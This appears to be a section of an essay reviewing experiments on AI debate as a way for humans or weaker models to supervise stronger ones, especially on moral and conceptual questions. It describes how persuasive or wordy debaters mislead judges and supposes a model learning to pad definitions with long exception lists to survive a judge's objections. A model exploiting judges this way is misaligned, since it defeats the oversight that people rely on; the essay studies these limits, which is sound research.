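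In a new experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. The subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban, so that few participants could rely on what they already knew. The model had got three of each person's four questions right when asked directly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. After talking to it, they were right 71 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by copying its direct answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment in detail.

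In a very short form of debate, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In a second experiment, people could search the internet to check the model's answers, but they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute such results partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They restrict their negative results to the simple methods they tested. Still, the experiment shows that access to outside information does not guarantee a useful check, because people can search until they find support for an answer they already trust.

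In a debate about ethics, a judge could similarly follow their own moral view when they have one and trust the more impressive debater when they don't. If that view is mistaken, the debate would not correct it, and no fact known to the researchers would reveal the mistake.

### What an answer key cannot show

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew an answer that the judge did not. This put the judge in the position of someone supervising a more knowledgeable system, and the researchers could count the judge's mistakes. The experiments cannot show that debate works on questions whose answers nobody knows.

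Suppose judges reach the right verdict in 90 percent of debates about science and software. To expect the same accuracy in ethics, developers would have to assume that judges' moral errors are no more common and no easier to exploit than their errors in those subjects. To test that assumption, developers would need correct moral answers, which they don't have. Irving's assumed error rate ε is hard to measure for the same reason.

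Using questions with known answers may also help the honest debater. Somebody read the story, ran the program or did the medical trial, and AI systems learn from text that reflects such work. The debater defending the true answer can therefore often draw on knowledge that the opponent has to explain away. By contrast, philosophers have written good arguments on both sides of many moral questions, so a model trained on their work may have no similar advantage when it defends the truth.

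Failures are easier to generalise than successes. If a wordy critic can mislead a judge about mathematics, where careful work would expose the trick, we have little reason to expect the same judge to resist that critic on a moral premise. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that model judges may find it substantially harder to recognise persuasive or flattering arguments on subjective questions.

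### Measuring something other than truth

Researchers who study debate on moral questions have to measure something other than the judge's accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers first asked four models for their opinions several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated in pairs, defending both sides, with a weaker model as judge. The researchers recorded who won and how often the judge chose the same side.

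Models won more often when they defended their own opinion. Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a sincere opinion can be false, and the models might also have won more often because the judge had learned the same opinions from similar training data. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating, so the researchers suspected that its own views strongly influenced its choices.

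A different model compared the arguments without being told which ones matched the debaters' own opinions. It rated the arguments that went against those opinions as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding the better-looking argument would therefore have trained the models differently from rewarding the winner. Without a correct answer, the study cannot show which reward would have been better.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) measured agreement in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. Three models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. There was no separate judge, and a discussion ended when the models gave the same verdict or after four rounds. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 percent of dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed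 theirs in 28 to 41 percent. So when GPT-4.1 and another model disagreed at first but later agreed, the other model had usually changed its verdict. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily adopted the verdict of the model that had answered before it. Because the format affected how readily GPT-4.1 changed its verdict, its agreement with another model is weak evidence about who behaved badly.

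Arguing over definitions is closer to the philosophical debates that Gettier's case started. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "lie". Five people with philosophical training and Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 60 of the counterexamples. The people accepted 32 percent on average, and the model 60 percent. The model accepted children's make-believe as a game without rules, for example, while four of the five people denied that it was a game.

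If Bob had to refute a definition, he would win about twice as often with this model judging as with these people judging. The people agreed with one another only moderately, so we can't assume their verdicts are correct either. In longer runs, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two repairs. A model trained to survive objections from such a judge might learn to write long lists of exceptions.

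Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected material that could help train or test a judge, but ran no debates. People with expertise in the subject rated 951 criticisms of arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other topics. They rated how strongly each criticism attacked an argument and how central its target was, rather than whether a conclusion such as utilitarianism is true, on the theory that people can agree about these ratings more easily than about the conclusion.

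One argument in the collection is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Another criticism, that the moral assumption is in the second premise, is correct. A judge can settle this kind of dispute by reading carefully, without any view about whom Bertie should marry.

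Cooper and colleagues think obfuscated arguments matter at least as much in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they asked for a clarity rating. Such a rating would identify vague arguments, but not the obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano built from formal logic, in which every step is clear and nobody knows which one is false.

To see how far discussion could reduce the experts' disagreements, Cooper and colleagues had four to six of them rate the same 52 criticisms separately and then discuss their differences for seven or eight hours. Most of the large disagreements disappeared, and the raters could agree on the strength of a criticism even when they disagreed about its conclusion. The three large disagreements that remained were about how to read a text, whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection, and how compelling the raters found an intuition.
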